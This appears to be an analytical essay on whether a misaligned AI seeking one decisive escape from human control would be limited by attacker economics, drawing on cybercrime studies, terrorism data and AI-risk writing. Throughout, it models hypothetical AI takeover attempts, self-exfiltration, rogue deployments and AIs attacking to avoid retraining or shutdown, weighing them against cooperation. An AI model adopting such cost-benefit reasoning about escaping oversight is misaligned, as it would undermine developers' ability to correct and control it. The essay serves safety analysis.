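# Whether a misaligned AI that needs only one decisive success escapes the economics that limit other attackers

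## The argument that one success is enough

Attacker economics is the study of how costs, expected gains and alternatives decide which attacks an attacker carries out. It usually deals with thieves. Someone who steals through computers for a living can fail most of the time, but over a year he has to take in more than he spends, or he will look for other work. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might not face this limit. If its only goal is to escape human control, and it has no use for money afterwards, then a thousand failures followed by one successful attempt would count as a complete success.

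Some people argue that the economics that limit other attackers would not restrain a misaligned AI, because one decisive success would outweigh any number of failures. In this one-success argument, a decisive success is an outcome after which humans could no longer stop or correct the AI. Breaking into one company's network falls far short of that, however much it harms the company, and confusing the two makes the argument look stronger than it is.

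### Why thieves leave most people alone

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper by Herley, gives the condition for a thief to profit as E{G} − C > 0. E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including failures, and C is the cost, which includes finding a victim worth attacking and turning the access into money. Turning access into money costs more than it may seem to, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Most accounts therefore escape harm mainly because no thief expects to profit from them, rather than because their owners take precautions.

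Businesses rely on the economic limits on ordinary attackers. A reader's comment under *Security mindset and the logistic success curve*, an online essay about software security, describes firms that accept a small yearly loss to fraud and skip more elaborate precautions because a hundredfold jump in fraud is unlikely. The comment limits the point to ordinary computer security and excludes advanced AI.

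Herley says his inequality would not limit attackers if the gain were infinite or the attack cost nothing. He dismisses both cases for criminals. If attacks were free, he points out, spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. But his analysis covers only attackers who are after money, and he leaves other attackers to later research. The one-success argument applies his two cases to a misaligned AI, on the view that its gain would be effectively infinite and its labour almost free.

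According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an attacker goes ahead when the chance of success is greater than the cost of the attack divided by the value of the target. If an attempt costs $1,000 and the prize is worth $10,000, the chance has to be better than one in ten. If the prize is worth a trillion dollars to the attacker, the chance only has to be better than one in a billion.

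### Four premises and four replies

No single text seems to lay out the whole argument, and a reader has to assemble it from several strands. The closest thing to a direct statement is in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which observes that defenders must secure many weak points while "offense needs only one success". Other writers supply the parts about cheap labour and about an attacker whom threats don't move. Put together, the argument has four premises:

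1. No attack has to make a profit.
2. One decisive success outweighs all the failures before it.
3. Cognitive labour, meaning the research, planning, coding and persuasion that an attack needs, is cheap, and an AI can get more of it by running more copies.
4. The AI has no reputation to protect and no repeat business to lose.

All four assume that such an AI exists and plans ahead. In an essay on when AI systems would have reason to "go rogue", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI that searches over plans, sticks to the one it chooses, cares about outcomes in the world, and looks far enough ahead to use any power it gains. Whether companies will build such systems is a separate dispute. The incidents of 2026 intensified it, though the experts in CTV News' *AI isn't the biggest cybersecurity problem. People are* still attributed real-world attacks to people.

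The easiest premise to accept is that a misaligned AI doesn't need its attacks to be profitable. The same is true of some existing attackers, such as intelligence services, which have never needed their break-ins to pay for themselves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as the main actors who might secretly tamper with an advanced AI model. Of these, only misaligned AI agents are new.

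Critics say a misaligned AI would still have a limited budget. A rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, needs chips and electricity, and probably some hired help. However large the eventual prize, it can spend only the money it can get now. A company can borrow against good prospects, but an AI could hardly do the same when its prospects depend on escaping human control. It could steal, and the forum post imagines an AI that hires people with money from hacked accounts. But for that part of its work, the AI would have the same trouble as ordinary criminals in turning a stolen password into cash that the bank can't take back.

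The argument depends mostly on the premise that one success outweighs every failure, which combines two different ideas. The first is that an AI or group of AIs might have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it would succeed in taking control if it tried. Carlsmith argues that an AI that could take over very easily could ignore the downside of failing, because it would hardly ever fail. The one-success argument needs the second idea, that an AI could fail again and again and the failures still wouldn't matter. Carlsmith's reasoning doesn't support this. When takeover is possible but far from certain, he also considers the AI's aversion to failure and how well it could do by behaving itself.

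Failure harms an attacker through detection risk, the chance that someone notices an attempt and responds in a way that ends or weakens further attempts. Carlsmith notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from it. A burglar who tries a locked door and leaves has lost very little, but an AI whose developers find it copying itself to an outside server may lose its access, and the developers will probably check its other copies too.

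The forum post proposes a "single domain theorem", which states that if the attacker can win in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. This is nearly true by definition, but winning in a "sufficient" domain can take several steps. In the post's own example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades a human to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. Defenders can stop this attack by blocking any one of the four steps. If each step had an even chance of working, the whole attack would work about one time in sixteen. The attacker therefore needs only one route but must succeed at every step along it, which the saying about offence leaves out. The post also includes a fictional story in which a misaligned AI gets past its alignment tests but still loses, because later monitoring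 detects the pattern of its actions.

The post also gives a better reason to expect attempts that are unlikely to succeed. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on an AI model that knows its developers will replace it within months, and that may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. Such an AI still has something to lose if it fails, but it has more to lose by waiting.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give the most concrete figures on cheap cognitive labour in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They imagine half a dozen experts, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would help to break codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that an AI system can generate and test a thousand new algorithms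 in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Using the AI then makes sense even if each of its attempts has a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success.

The example was about governments seeking scientific breakthroughs, and it covered only problems whose answers are easy to check. An AI can check a factoring algorithm in private and try out a software exploit on its own copy of the program, but it can't rehearse a whole takeover this way. At some point it can only test the plan by attempting it, where other people can see.

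Cheap labour also helps thieves. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes criminals who profit at low success rates by sending AI agents against huge numbers of victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that attacks on software with few users could soon become worthwhile. If that is right, falling costs weaken the economic limits on every kind of attacker and give no reason to single out a misaligned AI.

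Defenders gain labour as well. Carlsmith expects that a company's first superintelligent AI would arrive among many slightly weaker ones, some of which would already have spent a long time improving security and testing the monitoring. The forum post adds that a defensive AI may have lawful access to money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. But it has to obey the law, while its opponent can spread to any server it manages to hack. *The polarity problem* models the contest in terms of how long an AI attacker needs to develop an attack, how long an AI defender needs to develop its defence, and how far the defender lags behind. A defender with plenty of labour can still lose if the labour comes too late. Carlsmith also worries that the defending AIs might be misaligned themselves and join the other side, in which case the extra labour would make things worse.

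An attacker with no reputation to protect can still have something to lose. Attacking has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the attacker gives up, and for a misaligned AI that alternative might be trade. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI far more capable than any human that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc for making paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. In the model, the worst outcome for humans requires three conditions to hold together: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI that treats them better, and the AI is short-sighted. A patient AI does better by leaving people able to produce, because it cannot steal what they have not yet made.

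Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the similar idea that war destroys resources, so some bargain should leave both sides better off than fighting. He then argues that AIs and humans would be unusually bad at reaching such bargains, because each side would misjudge the other's strength and the AIs' growing power would keep undoing the terms. He thinks this bargaining model stops applying once the gap in power becomes extreme, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills.

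Generous and his co-authors go further and write that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". They offer no model for this, and several of the sanctions Thompson lists (fines, caps on electricity and compute, loss of internet access) would hinder an AI with almost any goal, as long as humans could still impose them. Trade is the weaker half of the reply. It works on an AI that wants a share of what humans own or make. An AI that mainly wants to avoid retraining or shutdown is harder to trade with, because that may be what its developers are least willing to offer.

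### Profit, scarcity and the risk of failure

The need for profit, scarcity and the risk of failure are separate constraints, and an AI could escape any one of them while still facing the other two. An AI that doesn't need profit therefore hasn't necessarily escaped economics altogether.

Some invented numbers help to distinguish them. Suppose that control over its own future is worth the equivalent of a trillion dollars to an AI, and that each attempt costs $1,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of decisive success. By the cost-over-value rule, each attempt is well worth making, and the AI doesn't need to turn a profit anyway. But it needs a million attempts on average to get one success. Those would cost a billion dollars, and the AI can't use the prize to fund them because it gets the prize only after it succeeds. Scarcity therefore limits an AI with a million dollars, which can afford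 only a thousand attempts and has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever succeeding.

If the AI instead had unlimited money, but each attempt carried a 1% chance that someone would notice and shut the whole effort down for good, it would still get only about a hundred attempts. Its chance of success would drop to roughly one in ten thousand.

The conclusion reverses if each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of decisive success. A thousand attempts would then almost certainly be enough, and even with the same risk of shutdown, the AI would have about a 50% chance of succeeding. Whether the one-success argument holds therefore depends on how likely each attempt is to work, what resources it takes and how often somebody notices.

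Whether the AI makes an attempt also depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff, and a risk-averse one values it at less. A risk-neutral AI might accept terrible odds for a vast prize, while a risk-averse AI might turn down quite good odds if its position under human control is tolerable. Even a risk-neutral AI has a reason to wait if a clumsy attempt now would ruin a better chance later.

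An AI with the goals this argument assumes would, almost by definition, not need its attacks to make a profit. Studies of human criminals can at most show how much protection would be lost without that need. The AI's goals don't determine whether it would face scarcity, which depends on the price of attack work and on whether an AI without an owner could get money and compute. Nor do they determine its risk of failure, which depends on what people notice and how they respond. An AI with no need for profit could still run out of money, or lose everything the first time someone spots an attempt.

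## What studies of human attackers show about costs

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, and many of them neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction were harmed in any year. This is hard to reconcile with the common advice that a system is only as safe as its weakest point. If attackers always found and used that point, most people with a bad password would already have lost their savings.

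### Attacks that work but don't pay

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that many possible attacks never happen because an attack on a whole population has to pay for itself on average, counting the failures. This is the same rule as Herley's inequality. Their example is a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. A thief who happens to know the name can get in, but finding out the dogs' names for a million accounts costs far more than the names are worth.

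Suppose, with invented figures, that finding each name takes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, and that one customer in a thousand uses the name as a password. If the thief finds a million names, he spends $1 million and gets into 1,000 accounts. The banks reverse his transfers from 900 of them, and he keeps $2,000 from each of the other 100, for a total of $200,000. He would have made a profit if he had looked up only those 100 customers, but he couldn't pick them out beforehand, so he spent $10,000 for each one he found.

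Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence. The thief's return depends on how careful the customers are as a group, so other customers' caution protects the careless ones. The protection also depends on the price of the research. At 20 cents a name the thief would break even, and at five cents he would make $150,000, so AI's effect on such costs matters to people outside the AI industry.

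### Telling victims apart

A thief could avoid most of this expense by attacking only people who are worth the effort. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, such as spam, from attacks that need work on each person. An attacker of the second kind reaches far fewer people, so she has to choose people who are worth much more than average. Wealth suits this approach because it is highly concentrated, and Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. The attacker ignores nearly everyone else because attacking them would lower her average return.

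In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley calls a target "viable" only if the thief can get the money out and keep it, so wealth alone doesn't make a target viable. He points out that everybody knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a sure way to get rich.

That paper treats the choice of victims as a sorting problem. An attack on a viable person brings a net gain G, and an attack on anyone else loses the cost C. Attacking everybody is profitable only if the viable share of the population is larger than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, the net gain from a successful attack must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise the attacker has to choose targets using clues such as where people live or what job they do, and will sometimes choose wrongly.

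Herley considers an attacker whose gain is nine times his cost and who, given one viable and one non-viable person, would rank them correctly nine times out of ten. If a tenth of the population is viable, his most profitable strategy catches about 82% of them, or 8.2% of the population. If only a hundredth is viable, it catches 34% of them, or 0.34% of the population. A tenfold drop in the density of victims therefore cuts the number he finds 24-fold. The number falls more than tenfold because he also has to be choosier, since a larger share of his guesses would otherwise be wrong, and so he passes over people who would have paid.

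The effect becomes stronger as victims become rarer. If the gain is 20 times the cost, a drop in viable people from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the number of victims found by a factor of 45, while a drop from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts it by a factor of 3,500. If the gain is 100 times the cost, the second drop still cuts the number about a thousandfold. Even at one in 100,000, when 2,000 people in a population of 200 million are viable, the attacker can profitably find only a handful of them.

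These figures come from a mathematical model that assumes bell-shaped distributions of scores, and the exact multiples depend on that assumption. Herley's real-world evidence is more limited. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although the scammers could have claimed to be from anywhere. He argues that scammers make the emails absurd on purpose. Sending them costs almost nothing, but the correspondence afterwards takes a lot of work, and a ridiculous story puts off people who would answer a few messages and then back out. It's a good explanation, but he infers it from the emails, not from anything the scammers told him.

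Better clues would help the attacker choose targets, but he needs data from many victims to learn which traits they share. In his paper on cybercrime and scale, Herley compares the task with medical screening. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find traits that are 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. A positive mammogram is only about 14 or 15 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors had decades of data.

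Users are also safer when their weaknesses differ. In another of Herley's examples, an attacker catches 34% of the viable targets when they all share one weakness, but only about 2% when they are divided evenly among 20 weaknesses. Nearly all users could escape even if each is vulnerable to some attack, because no single attack works on enough people to pay for itself.

### Two million attack records

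*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) is the largest test of such ideas. Earlier research had found that web attackers were using about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities, or flaws, in public databases, although much security advice assumes that attackers will sooner or later use every one they can. The paper tries to explain why attackers did not use the rest.

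In their model, an attacker pays a large sum up front for an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and almost nothing to keep using it. The exploit works on fewer machines as time passes, because owners install fixes. The attacker's best plan is to go on using it until it brings in too little, and only then to pay for another. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best time to switch is

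T* = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · M ]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, M is the number of additional machines that the new exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. An expensive exploit makes him wait longer. He switches sooner if each machine is worth more to him or if the new exploit reaches many machines that the old one doesn't.

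Several predictions follow. Mass attackers should use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would mostly break into machines they can already break into. They should also prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and leave at least 100 days or so between one exploit and the next.

The researchers could not observe these decisions directly, so they examined pairs of consecutive attacks in records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. If attackers avoid unnecessary work, most pairs should involve the same vulnerability twice. Pairs with different vulnerabilities in different versions of a program should be less common. Pairs with different vulnerabilities in the same version should be the rarest, because the attacker has done extra work to attack software they could already attack.

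Pairs that used the same vulnerability twice were the most common in all four types of software. The full predicted order held for plug-ins. Office-type programs had no pairs of the other two kinds, which fits the model but doesn't test the rest of the ranking. The results for servers were mixed, and for Internet Explorer the last two kinds were in the reverse of the predicted order.

The Internet Explorer result depended on a single pair of vulnerabilities in version 7. The exploit for one was practically a copy of the exploit for the other, with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so the second took almost no work to make. Without that pair, the results followed the predicted order. The researchers found this explanation only after their prediction had failed, so it counts for less than a successful prediction would. But it's probably the most interesting detail in the paper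 for anyone thinking about AI, because it shows that attackers made a redundant exploit when doing so took very little effort.

Attackers were also slow to switch exploits. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit as the first in about 20% of cases. A computer became more likely to receive an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one only after around 800 days.

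The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to test how the number of attacked machines varied with the delay between attacks, the difficulty of the exploit and the damage it could do. The effects were in the predicted directions once the researchers adjusted for differences between users. Without that adjustment, the effect of delay was the opposite of what was predicted in the simplest version of the regression. Even tiny effects are statistically significant with more than two million rows of data, and the regression explained only about a tenth of the variation, so these results do not confirm the exact formula. The evidence is much stronger for the broad finding that mass attackers reuse old tools for years.

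The records don't identify the attackers or show what they earned, so the researchers used the severity of a vulnerability as a stand-in for revenue and an official rating of its difficulty for cost. Other explanations also fit the results. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, and they are busy. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out. Their data, collected in 2013, cover only attacks that Symantec's software recognised, on customers who had agreed to share their records.

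The study also leaves out hackers who choose a few valuable targets and prepare carefully for each. A misaligned AI trying to get into its developer's servers would be more like those hackers than like the mass attackers in the data.

### Thieves, hijackers and terrorists

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) calculates what an undiscovered vulnerability is worth to a thief who robs one organisation after another. It divides the average profit from one theft, after allowing for failure and punishment, by the chance that each theft reveals the vulnerability to defenders. If the average profit is $50,000 and each theft has a 10% chance of revealing the vulnerability, the vulnerability is worth $500,000. If the chance rises to 20%, it's worth half as much, even if the police catch nobody.

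A thief can try to get around this by automating the attack and robbing everyone before a fix arrives. But many break-ins at once are hard to hide, and in the model a single mistake can make him lose everything he has taken. If each additional victim adds one percentage point to the chance of losing everything, he does best to stop at about fifty victims.

Schechter and Smith assume that thieves won't carry out attacks on which they expect to lose money, but they don't assume this of terrorists. They comment only briefly on terrorists, noting that they can also spread the cost of finding a vulnerability over many victims. Unlike thieves, terrorists benefit from damage even if they take nothing, and they probably think they have less to lose if they are caught. In the formula, the value of the damage therefore replaces the value of the loot, and the punishment term is smaller. The chance of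 giving the vulnerability away stays the same, because a fix keeps out terrorists as well as thieves.

Aircraft hijacking offers evidence on how people with such motives respond when attacks become harder and riskier. American airports began screening all passengers in early 1973, using metal detectors and other measures. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978), the economist William Landes found that hijackings then dropped sharply, and estimated that dozens more would have occurred over the next few years without the screening and the greater risk of capture. Some hijackers in that period demanded ransoms, but many just wanted a flight to Cuba.

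When one kind of attack becomes harder, terrorists may switch to another. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Assassinations also increased when governments fortified embassies. The terrorists didn't need a profit and didn't give up their cause, but they still avoided methods that had become difficult, presumably because they had only so many members, weapons and chances.

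Both sides of the argument about AI can use this result. It suggests that an AI would respond to costs even if it didn't care about money, but also that it would look for another route if one were blocked. How much the other route helps depends on the attacker's goal. A terrorist who kidnaps a diplomat instead of hijacking a plane still gets publicity, but an AI that wants a decisive success gains little from merely getting into one more company's network.

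The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo resembled the attacker in the one-success argument more closely than most human groups do. It wanted to kill on a vast scale, had plenty of money and trained scientists, and kept trying after repeated failures. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig and colleagues, describes the sect's weapons work based on interviews with former members. The sect tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, killing about twenty people and injuring many more in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It rushed the subway attack, using an impure batch, because it expected a police raid. The sect also spent tens of millions of dollars on a plant meant to produce sarin by the ton, but the plant never worked as planned.

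A business with these results would have closed the programme, and Aum's persistence is what the one-success argument predicts. But persistence and money weren't enough. The sect had trouble making the agents and spreading them, and its fear of the police ruined its timing. Danzig and his co-authors take little reassurance from this. They compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, where getting several empty chambers is little guide to what a loaded one would do. Aum is also a single case, studied because it got further than other groups, so it can't be used to estimate how often a determined group would succeed.

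### What is left without the need for profit

Using dogs' names to break into accounts is unprofitable for a thief who spends $1,000 on each account he opens and takes only $200 from it on average. An attacker who valued access itself at $50,000 an account would go ahead, but he would still need about $1,000 for each success, because his motive doesn't change the cost. If he had only $300, he would probably fail.

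The difficulty of turning access into money affects almost only thieves. Herley observes that in much non-financial cybercrime, an attacker's work is done once they get in. In one of his examples, attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts, then wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account. Herley thinks they would have struggled to make any money from the access they had, but they didn't need to make money to wipe his data. State hackers don't need to profit either, so they can stop once they have stolen a file.

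Low victim density is a much weaker defense against an attacker who needs only one success than against a thief. The thousandfold drop in victims occurs because a thief skips people when the average attempt on them would lose money. An attacker who doesn't care about the average has no reason to skip them. If he picks targets at random, a tenfold fall in density means he needs about ten times as many attempts to get his first success, which is still a serious obstacle if his resources are limited. Variety also protects less well against him, for the same reason. It makes each weakness less profitable, but an attacker who needs one way in can choose one weakness and ignore the other nineteen.

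But he can't ignore the number of attempts. Herley points out that an attacker with a fixed budget may have to be choosier than profit alone would require, because he could run out of money before his first success.

An attacker can be work-averse without seeking profit. Allodi and colleagues allow "revenue" to mean admiration on hacker forums, and their argument assumes only that attacks take effort the attacker could use elsewhere. A misaligned AI with limited computing power would fit that description, and would have the same reason to start with easy vulnerabilities and reuse whatever works. But the mass attackers in the study used one exploit per program version because one was enough. If defenders blocked it, the attackers could move on to other people's machines. An AI that needed to get into one particular data centre would need a second exploit if the first were blocked, and the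 study gives no reason to think it wouldn't make the effort to get one.

The researchers suggest that defenders might do better to filter out the few popular exploits than to install every update, since updates can break other software. That may be sensible for a business worried about mass attacks, but it would be bad advice for a company guarding an AI model against an intruder who wants only that company's servers.

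Herley's work on cybercrime makes the same distinction. He accepts that a defender facing one sufficiently motivated attacker, who will keep trying until something works, has to block every possible attack. But he argues that not everyone can be in that position, because even with two million criminals online, internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. This is a good argument for ordinary users, but an AI developer can't rely on it, because a misaligned AI trying to escape control would have only a few organisations to defeat, with its developer first among them. The AI also wouldn't need to search for viable victims, since it would know where its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) were stored, or at least whose computers they were on.

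Hiding in a crowd therefore protects targets less well against AI than against human attackers. Discovery is a more dependable protection, because once an attack reveals a vulnerability, defenders can fix it, whatever the attacker wanted. Herley also notes that attacks on millions of people are very visible and attract more defensive effort, which would hinder an AI that tried to make up for a low success rate with a huge number of attempts.

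Only some of Aum's difficulties would apply to an AI. An AI that needed to make a physical weapon would have to get materials, equipment and people, and might meet many of the same delays and accidents. An attack entirely in software would avoid most of them. Human groups also have trouble recruiting skilled people who share their aims and can keep a secret, whereas an AI with enough computing power could run more copies of itself. The copies might not all cooperate, but the AI wouldn't have to train each one from scratch.

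The human evidence is most likely to go out of date if the cost of skilled work falls, because that cost accounts for nearly all the restraint in these studies. In the work-averse model, as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, the attacker will again use any vulnerability at any time, whether or not he wants money. The copied Internet Explorer exploit was a small example of this with human programmers. If AI made most exploits that cheap, the years-long delays in Symantec's records would be a poor guide to how either criminals or a misaligned AI would behave.

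## Models of the choice between attacking and cooperating

When attacks get cheaper to carry out, more of them become worth making. But an AI that could attack could instead keep doing the work its developers gave it, and the price of an exploit doesn't affect how good that alternative is.

### The threshold for one attempt

Imagine an AI with a single chance to take control. V is the value it places on success, F is the value it places on failure, and C is the value of cooperating with its developers instead. The attempt costs k whether or not it works. If the chance of success is p, attacking is worth pV + (1 − p)F − k on average. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average, attacks when that comes to more than C. Rearranged, the condition is

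p > (C − F + k)/(V − F)

When failure and leaving the target alone are both worth nothing, C and F drop out and the model reduces to the cost-over-value rule for ordinary attackers.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0, and that making the attempt doesn't reduce either value. If cooperation is worth 0.001, the AI attacks whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%. If cooperation is worth 0.3, an AI with the same abilities and the same prize attacks only if its chance is above 30%.

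The one-success argument is right that a huge prize makes k negligible, but it's less clear that it makes C negligible too. An AI that mainly wants to do mathematics might get a third of what it wants by working for a university. If it cared ten times as much about mathematics, V and C would both grow tenfold, and the threshold would stay at a third. But if it wants as much mathematics as possible, and would fill galaxies with computers to get it, a university job is worth almost nothing compared with a successful attack.

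The value of failure can matter as much. Suppose failure means deletion, and the AI thinks deletion is as bad as success is good, so that F is −1. It then needs a 50% chance of success if cooperation is worth 0, and a 65% chance if cooperation is worth 0.3. If instead the developers are about to retrain the AI, and it regards retraining as no better than a failed attempt, then C equals F. Only k remains in the numerator, and with a big enough prize the AI would attack at almost any odds. The one-success argument fits such an AI well, but it depends on the AI expecting cooperation to turn out no better than failure, as well as on the big prize.

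### Why a tiny cost can still be too much

An AI may lack the resources for an attack even when they are negligible compared with what it would gain, because it can't borrow against that future gain to get them.

Suppose an AI has $100,000 and can choose between an attack that costs $1,000 and works one time in a thousand, and one that costs $50,000 and works one time in ten. With a trillion-dollar prize and nothing to lose, both are easily worth their cost. If the AI spends everything on the $1,000 attack, it gets a hundred attempts, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If it spends everything on the $50,000 attack, it gets two attempts, and its chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. So the AI should choose the more expensive attack, even though it doesn't need either attack to be profitable.

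This amounts to ranking attacks by their chance of success per dollar, which is two in a million for the expensive attack and one in a million for the cheap one. (When the chances are large, the exact measure is −log(1 − p) per dollar, since a second success adds nothing.) The ranking can change with prices. If the cheap attack fell to $400, the AI could afford 250 attempts and would have about a 22% chance of success. The ranking can also change with the budget. With only $40,000, the AI couldn't make the expensive attempt at all, but forty cheap ones would give it about a 4% chance.

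For an AI that is short of money, k is therefore a poor measure of what it gives up by making an attempt. If the AI spends $50,000 on an attempt with a 5% chance of success, it gives up the 10% chance that the same money would have bought elsewhere. A bigger prize doesn't make this loss negligible, because the AI gives up a chance at the same prize.

If defenders doubled both prices by improving security, the AI with $100,000 could afford only one expensive attempt, and its chance of success would fall from 19% to 10%. A thief who had been making a small profit would probably give up, but the AI would still try. The calculation treats each attempt as independent and assumes that nobody reacts to the failures, which favors the AI.

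### Why a weaker AI has less reason to fight

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because doing so helps achieve most goals. It is easy to infer that such AIs would come into conflict with humans. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that this worry has less force for an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. The lower the AI's chance of success, the less reason it has to fight rather than cooperate.

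An invented example shows how much the second effect could add. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, there is no penalty for trying, and the value an AI places on cooperation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If such AIs have a 90% chance of winning, 90% of them attack and 81% of all the AIs end up in control. If they have a 10% chance, 10% attack and only 1% of all the AIs end up in control. Reducing the chance of winning by a factor of nine therefore reduces the overall risk by a factor of 81.

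The result depends on a fair number of AIs having something to gain from cooperating. If developers deleted every misaligned AI they found, C would be close to F for nearly all of them, and weak AIs would attack about as readily as strong ones. For a world in which reliably safe AIs are out of reach, Shulman suggests that developers could make cooperation more attractive by building AIs whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and by making believable commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it gets by winning.

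An AI might also attack to gain something less than control of the world. Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI might turn on its creators just to act more independently, or to be able to resist a takeover by a more powerful AI. The point at which it turns would depend on its goals and what it already has. A smaller aim lowers V, but it may raise the chance of success by much more.

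F measures only how bad failure is for the AI, but a failed attack could also harm people. Sotala worries about an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without causing human extinction. Shulman's argument implies that such an attempt is less likely.

### Ambition, inhibition and the alternative to going rogue

Carlsmith breaks the same choice into more parts. In his account, the AI compares its best plan for going rogue with its best alternative. "Ambition" is how much it wants the power the plan would bring, and "inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. "Failure aversion" is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and "non-rogue satisfaction" is how good the alternative looks to it. In terms of the threshold, V is roughly ambition minus inhibition, failure aversion lowers F, and non-rogue satisfaction is C.

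He illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to leave the country and live under another name. Suppose, using invented scores, that life with the money is worth 10 to her, that the lying and stealing subtract 3, and that every failure ends in prison, which is worth 0. If her present life is worth 6, she needs a 6/7 chance of success, or about 86%, so she stays honest. If she hates her job and her present life is worth only 2, she needs just 29%, so she steals. If she likes her job but half of all failed attempts go unnoticed and she goes back to work, F rises to 3 and the threshold falls from 86% to 75%.

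The company could protect itself by securing the payment system, making the job better, or hiring people who would hate to steal. Carlsmith distinguishes "option control", which changes what an AI can do and what results from its actions, from "motivation control", which changes what it wants. He thinks the debate about AI has concentrated on the extreme forms of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or security that would hold whatever the AI wanted. Societies use a mixture of the two against crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it's wrong.

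An AI's ambition depends on which victories are available to it. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the same analysis, describes someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, prosperous kingdom but could win it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that relies on human-run power stations and chip factories might have a similar problem. If it needed help from other AIs with different goals, it would probably also have to share the gains with them. The one-success argument tends to assume the most attractive victory, but the victories an AI could achieve may be worth much less.

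Most agents also want more than one thing. The same essay describes a person who wants to spend the coming week with their family and also to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let this person check repeatedly that the paperclip existed, but it would also keep them away from home for a month, so they would rather be slightly less sure about the paperclip. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the example of an AI that takes over the world to make certain it has produced at least one paperclip. Carlsmith answers that the example is silly but instructive, because it works only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over.

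He argues that much of the classic case for expecting AI takeover assumes that takeover would be easy. If it were, the AI could ignore the risk of failure. Its inhibitions would also matter less, because an AI with many routes to power could look for one that didn't conflict with them. It would then attack if V were greater than C + k, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, by contrast, could strongly prefer being in charge and still decline to attack.

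Inhibition doesn't always fit into a formula. An AI that weighs its aversion to lying against the prize will lie if the prize is large enough, but one that simply refuses to lie won't do so for a prize of any size. In another essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith places most of his hope for safe motives in AIs that would refuse in this way, rejecting rogue actions for what they are instead of comparing their long-term results. A misaligned AI might still have such inhibitions, since training could give it the wrong goals and still teach it not to pursue them by force.

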